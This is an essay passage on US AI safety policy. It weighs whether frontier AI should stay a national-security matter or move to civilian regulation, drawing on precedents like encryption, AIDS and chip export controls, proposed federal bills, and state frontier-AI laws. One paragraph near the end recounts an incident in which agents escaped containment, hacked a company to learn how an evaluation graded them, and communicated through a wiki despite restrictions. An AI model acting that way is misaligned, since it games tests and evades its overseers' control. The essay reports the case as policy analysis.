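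The more forceful emergency measures have supported fossil fuels. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency to speed up fossil fuel projects, and since that May the Energy Department has ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. In Hansen's terms this is replacement, because energy supply came to be treated as a security issue as climate change stopped being treated as one. American presidents have worried about energy supplies since the oil crises of the 1970s, so climate advocates did not cause this change. Still, those who had asked for emergency powers could see how easily another president could use them for the opposite purpose.

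The change of strategy has also reduced the government's expertise. In March 2025 the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in more than a decade, and the Pentagon cancelled research on the subject. *West Point ordered professors not to teach human causes of climate change* (Sampson, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by Adam Kalkstein, who taught climate science at the army's academy for many years. He alleges that officials ordered instructors to stop teaching that humans contribute to climate change and then fired him. No court has yet tested his account.

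### Exit, neglect and frames that never took hold

Counting speeches would show the same decline in all these cases, but the cases differ in who has the power, money and staff afterwards.

| | Returned to ordinary policy | Neglected | Never took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional powers | End, or pass to ordinary law | May remain, with few people watching | Never existed |
| Money and staff | Continue in a civilian budget | Shrink along with the attention | Never depended much on the frame |
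| Nearest example | AIDS treatment after 2003 | Climate expertise in US security agencies since 2025 | Climate change at the UN Security Council |

AIDS does not fit neatly in the first column, because health agencies had run most of the response throughout. It returned to ordinary policy mainly in that officials stopped using security language, while the clinics stayed open. Being part of ordinary policy did not permanently protect AIDS programs either. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, which interrupted treatment in many countries. That July the Senate removed a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cuts, but in September the UN secretary-general proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026.

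If AI safety returned to ordinary policy, a civilian body would keep testing models under a law and a budget of its own. It would have to compete for that money every year, and its results would be harder to demonstrate than PEPFAR's. PEPFAR's supporters could count the people taking pills, and the government estimated that the programme had saved about 25 million lives. A testing centre can't count the people saved by a disaster it prevented, so a sceptical legislator may conclude, as many people did after Y2K, that the danger was exaggerated. Routine results, such as the number of serious faults that developers fixed before release, would be a partial substitute.

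Neglect would be worse for expertise than for funding, because a legislature can restore a budget in a year but cannot quickly replace people who know how to test a frontier model. Many of them would leave for the companies whose models they test, where they can earn more. Security powers such as classified thresholds and export rules can stay in force after the people who understood them have gone, so officials could still shut down a model but would be less able to tell whether they should. This resembles what Hansen calls silencing, because the argument ends without being settled.

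Advocates could drop the security frame and lose little funding if it had never taken hold, because the money would have come for other reasons. In the United States, the frame has now taken hold for AI's cyber abilities. The Commerce Department shut down two models worldwide in June 2026, and the Security Council did nothing comparable about AIDS or the climate. But the frame may not have taken hold for the danger that AI systems escape human control. American officials have mentioned that danger from time to time, but the government's classified threshold for frontier models measures only hacking ability. Researchers who work on loss of control and describe it as a national security problem may therefore get a sympathetic hearing but no budget, roughly as the Pacific islands did in 2007.

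## Which exits are open to AI, and whether to take them

AI is unlikely to stop being treated as a security issue through loss of attention any time soon, because incidents keep drawing officials' attention to it. The remaining exits are changes of law and treaties. Six conditions helped other issues leave by those routes.

| Condition | Where it helped | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | Encryption, satellites | Strong for chips, divided for models |
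| Knowledge already abroad | Encryption | True of slightly older models, not of the newest |
| A civilian body ready to take over | Encryption, satellites | Exists, but has few powers and no settled methods |
| Court review | Encryption, phone records | Possible against some measures, very limited against export orders |
| A rival's consent | Antarctica | Unnecessary for a domestic exit, missing for a joint one |
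| Low military value | Antarctica, biological weapons | Absent |

Judging by the last two rows, AI as a whole is unlikely to leave national security framing by treaty. Armies gave up germ weapons and Antarctic bases because they did not much want them, whereas Trump has told the armed forces to adopt frontier models faster. The talks with China have so far produced little more than a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Encryption is a more useful precedent because armies and spies valued it highly too, but most of it still left national security framing, except for the military versions.

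Software companies in the 1990s mostly wanted the government to leave them alone, but AI companies are less united. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements on developers and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. A company that already works closely with the testers has less to fear from them than a newcomer does. More of the pressure to leave the national security framing may come from customers. A commentary in CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would run American AI agents if their makers had to keep a remote off switch, and notes that Europe is already trying to rely less on American technology. The same argument freed encryption, but encryption companies could point to sales they had lost, while lost sales of AI models are still mostly a prediction.

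Foreign capability is a weaker argument against controls on AI than it was against controls on encryption. By 1999 a foreign customer could buy encryption as strong as anything American firms sold. Foreign AI developers are usually some months behind American ones. A Chinese model could find every vulnerability in the report that led to the June shutdown of Fable 5, so the shutdown order probably kept little from China. But American firms nearly always have a newer model that nobody abroad can match, and officials can argue for control again with each one.

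Congress could do more about the need for a civilian successor than about any other condition. The Commerce Department had been licensing civilian exports for decades when encryption moved there, but CAISI, its AI testing centre, depends on voluntary agreements. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework for frontier AI and found that it relied on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. There was no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to develop the methods later with the firms it would be measuring. The institute was especially worried about the order of the steps, because Congress can cancel state AI laws with a single provision, but building what replaces them will take years.

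These gaps are a reason to leave slowly, but they don't show that the security agencies would do better. The NSA has no established way to measure loss of control either. Unlike a civilian tester, it also has a reason to leave some software flaws unfixed. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns on those grounds against reacting to Mythos with state control.

### Looser chip rules under the same law

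Commercial pressure can loosen export controls on AI chips without a change of law. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive lobbied Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. Critics pointed out that the export statute forbids licence fees and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

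That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be denied. It required independent testing of the chips in the United States and limited each product's sales to China to half of its American sales. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres tightened the controls again.

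Hardly anything changed on the four questions. The White House and the Commerce Department still decide, under the same statute and for the same stated reason, and a private letter could end the H200 sales as abruptly as one stopped the H20 sales. The policy changed, but the chips are still treated as a security matter, so this was not really a partial exit.

It may not last, either. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip sales in much the way it can block arms sales. Congress put satellites back under arms export controls in 1998, after a suspected leak to China and reports about a donor's influence. Future critics could tell a similar story about a president who takes a share of the revenue from chip sales to a rival. The sales also depended on China, whose officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

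### Suing the Pentagon

The main test of the courts so far has been the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after the company set limits on military use of its models. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that power to deal with suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems, whereas this dispute was about an American company's conditions of use.

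The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. Rasser recalls that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures later that month and ruled in August that they were an illegal punishment for criticism. The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and a divided panel later sided with the Pentagon.

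These results are compatible if judges will protect a company's right to criticise the government but are reluctant to tell the armed forces what to buy. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case also succeeded on free speech grounds. Neither Anthropic ruling settles how dangerous a model must be before officials can withdraw it from the public. Export orders are even harder to challenge, and no judge ruled on the June order.

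The dispute is also one of the better arguments for leaving the national security framing. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were safety measures, whether or not a supplier should impose them on an army. Officials used a security power against the company for insisting on them. An AI safety policy that depends on such powers therefore needs officials to agree with it.

### Three plans for federal control

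Several plans in Congress would replace improvised orders with rules. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced in the House on 23 July with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opened with a section on CAISI. That draft was dated 2 June, the day Trump assigned the NSA to decide which models count as covered.

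According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, have independent auditors check each year whether they follow it, and issue a report before releasing a new model. The catastrophic risks include help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. Licensed private organisations would also continually assess whether the very largest developers' plans were good enough. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

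Obernolte and Trahan want the Commerce Department in charge because they think AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (quoted in Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026, *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*). Their bill would keep an emergency power, but with conditions that Lutnick did not face in June. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could demand a fast hearing at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

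The clause that matters most for an exit from security treatment would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". That would prevent secret orders on those grounds, but perhaps not orders like Lutnick's, because a future secretary could cite the same export rules and argue that the restriction was not based on imminent catastrophe. To prevent a repeat of what happened in June, the sponsors would also need to amend the export statute.

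After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. The bill is aimed at AI systems that "go rogue" or resist human control, the danger that the government's classified threshold leaves out. It would therefore make an official with national tools responsible for a danger to all of humanity. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered another version that would leave the power to slow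 or halt models with private companies, but the Senate blocked it in September.

Critics think off switches could make things worse. In an essay published by the University of Florida (2026), lawyers and technologists say the idea comes from science fiction and that they would rather regulate concrete problems. CyberScoop's commentary argues that a switch built into systems that run banks and power grids would deliberately weaken them, since an attacker could look for it too. This objection is stronger against switches inside customers' systems than against an order telling a developer to stop serving a model from its own computers, which is roughly what happened in June.

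*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026, uses the most military language of the three. It names no sponsor and promises to treat AI the way the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. On 7 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who used to work for the CIA, called for a joint committee of both houses on AI, like the one Congress had for nuclear energy in the 1940s (Slotkin, 2026). Her post does not mention the framework.

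The November framework has three parts. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards, and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would have full access to the leading developers' models and buildings and would work on site, as they do at big banks and nuclear power plants. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass independent tests before use, and contractors that hid serious risks could face penalties.

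Despite its vocabulary, this plan would move AI towards ordinary regulation in two ways. It would publish the standard that the NSA now keeps secret and apply safety rules to military systems, which the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exempt. But the examiners would look only at national security, so they would not assess harms such as discrimination. Intelligence agencies would also help write the scale.

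AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to nuclear analogies in general, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the comparison overemphasizes weapons. That objection holds for attempts to stop AI from spreading, but the November framework borrows mainly from the rules for running dangerous facilities safely, which are more like factory inspections than a non-proliferation treaty. Slotkin's precedent, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977), carries a different risk, because it held many of its meetings in secret and grew close to the agency it oversaw.

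### What the states have already done

US states have no armies or intelligence agencies to hand AI safety to, so they have dealt with it through ordinary law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and makes companies report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers may still leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

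New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

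These laws differ considerably from the federal arrangements on the four questions. Legislatures passed them in public, anyone can read the standards, and companies can challenge penalties in court. But a state cannot check a company's claims against secret intelligence, and the existing laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is carrying out SB 53, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. If auditors and reporting systems work in California or Illinois, Congress will have a civilian model to copy.

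Congress may instead override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

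The letter mentions national security once, as one of the things at stake, and otherwise reads like a demand for product regulation. Its signatories also described the danger as "plausibly existential", so people can evidently hold that view without asking security agencies to take charge.

Any bill not passed by early January will lapse with the old Congress. Democrats won both houses in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though it would still need Trump's signature. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set guardrails quickly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October covering catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce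 Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

The choice of committee for AI safety will matter a good deal. Commerce committees normally hear from companies, consumer groups and standards bodies, mostly in public. A new joint committee could be equally open, but one closely modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would routinely hold closed hearings from the start.

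### Keep it civilian, reform it or watch it

Critics of the present arrangement disagree about whether the security agencies' involvement is the problem. Leicht would keep AI policy civilian because he expects contracts, secrets and budgets to make any other choice very hard to reverse. The chip rules and the June order have partly proved him right. But his advice was easiest to follow in early 2025, when little had happened, and it doesn't cover what officials should do when a company tells them its model can break into widely used software.

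Rasser starts from that day. The statutory review agency he proposes would also need enough money to do its work and a way to recognise allied countries' reviews. It would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and any other developer with a comparable model, which would probably protect companies better than the present system. But a permanent agency with "security" in its name would attract the staff, secrets and defenders that Leicht worries about. Rasser's proposal would make security treatment fairer, and that might make it last longer.

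Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen warn Congress that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices, a problem that even a well-designed system could have. Fidler had developed the idea in a law article, "Cybersecurity Mission Creep", whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. Policymakers have recast subjects as different as misinformation, antitrust rules and children's use of social media as cybersecurity problems. The label then seems to override other considerations, and people defer to specialists, so it becomes harder to see who chose what. With a frontier model, for example, someone still has to weigh the harm to a hospital that loses a useful tool against the harm to a company that an attacker might hit, even if the decision is called a cybersecurity matter.

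Frontier models can hack, and an executive of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that their cyber capabilities pose credible risks, so the label fits AI better than it fits children's social media. Fidler and Kristoffersen's warning still applies, but more narrowly. The results of a hacking test can justify a measure against hacking, but they don't show who should run AI policy in general. The government has partly decided that question by choosing the NSA as gatekeeper.

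In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) accept a view that Leicht resists, that advanced AI has already gone from commercial software to a technology governments see as a strategic national asset. They argue that models breaking out of their test environments show why it needs independent oversight. This is realistic about how officials now think. However, strategic assets tend to get overseers with security clearances, who may be independent of the company but not of the agencies that want to use the asset. Illinois's auditors will not have that problem, although they will see less than overseers with clearances would.

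### If the dangers are real

Leaving might still be a mistake if AI is as dangerous as its critics and some of its makers believe. Rita Floyd, a British scholar of security ethics, adapts the idea of a just war to this kind of question in *The Morality of Security* (2019). In her account, a government may securitize an issue only if five conditions hold:

- There is an objective threat to the existence of something.
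- That thing deserves protection.
- The government sincerely means to protect it.
- The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
- Security measures are more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

The measures themselves must suit the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights.

She also sets conditions for ending a securitization. A government must end an unjust one immediately, and a just one once it has neutralised the original threat and any related new ones. Ideally it should announce the change publicly, withdraw the security language and the measures together, and repair the damage so that the issue does not return. The announcement is harder than it sounds, because of Hansen's point about declarations, but a published rule or statute can achieve much of the same effect, as the encryption rule of January 2000 did.

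Some of AI's dangers meet these conditions better than others. AI-assisted hacking is serious, but most of it threatens data, money and services rather than a country's existence. The Frontier Model Forum's witness also said that the capabilities had followed a long trend rather than jumped unexpectedly, and a legislature can prepare for a danger that develops that way. Exceptional measures would be much easier to justify against a model that helped someone start a pandemic, or one that escaped human control altogether, if that is possible. Yet the government's strongest procedure is for hacking, the hardest of the three dangers to call existential, and it has no comparable test for the other two. Its measures therefore do not meet Floyd's requirement that they suit the threat.

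Taken literally, her rule about neutralising the threat could keep a justified securitization going indefinitely, because nobody can unlearn how to build a capable model and safeguards will need attention for as long as people use such models. Her other conditions, that security measures do the least harm possible and work better than the alternatives, suggest a better test. Exceptional powers would no longer be justified once an ordinary regulator could control the danger about as well, with less secrecy and more chance of appeal, even though the danger remained. Governments already leave the dangers of aircraft and medicines to ordinary regulators.

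Thumfart (2022), in *The (Il)legitimacy of Cybersecurity*, applied Floyd's theory to cybersecurity using the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that problems should be handled at the lowest level able to do so. He concluded that nation-states should avoid far-reaching securitization, particularly of public debate online. Subsidiarity suits software flaws, which companies and hospitals can fix themselves if they are told in time. It suits pandemics less well, because one careless laboratory or developer could endanger everybody.

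The government should probably start moving hacking out of the security system as soon as a civilian body can order a temporary halt and a court can review the order. For biological weapons, it has reason to keep some secrecy and some emergency power for longer, under a statute that expires unless Congress votes to renew it. Loss of control has hardly entered the security system in practice, and assigning responsibility for it to a civilian body now would be easier than transferring it later.

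### Splitting the work

A compromise would be to leave weapons-related risks with the security agencies and move all other AI safety work out. The encryption settlement was of this kind, and so, in part, was Biden's 2024 memorandum, which sent nuclear and classified tests to the agencies and left the rest with the civilian institute. Each side would keep the work it does best, with the Energy Department judging which facts about a bomb are dangerous and a standards agency running public consultations.

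The main weakness is that a frontier model can't be split into military and civilian products, as encryption was. The State Department could keep export controls on a military code machine and lift them from a web browser because the two were separate products. The same AI model answers homework questions and writes attack code, and it may or may not obey its operators.

Incidents are just as hard to divide between safety and security. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) recounts the Hugging Face case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked a company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository. AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the systems pursued goals their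 makers had not intended. The same events look like intrusions through weak controls to a cybersecurity specialist. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the two groups.

Under a split, both agencies would have a claim to the case, and the one that can classify evidence would have the advantage. A civilian investigator would need the agents' logs to learn why they had misbehaved, and those logs would contain working attacks. If the NSA took the logs, loss-of-control research would lose some of its best evidence. The boundary would also tend to shift in the NSA's favor, because almost any failure by a capable agent involves breaking into a computer.

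Dividing the information between public and secret might work better than dividing up the risks. A civilian agency would lead on every kind of risk and publish its standards, its findings and the reasons for any order, but keep attack code, pathogen methods and test questions secret. Congress has already set up something similar for dangerous pathogens. The health and agriculture departments, neither of which is a security agency, register and inspect the laboratories that hold them, and the FBI checks the people who have access.

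Some of the civilian staff would need clearances, and the law would have to specify who settles disagreements between the two sides about a file. The five-agency vote on satellite licences did not last, because Congress did not trust Commerce to protect the secrets.
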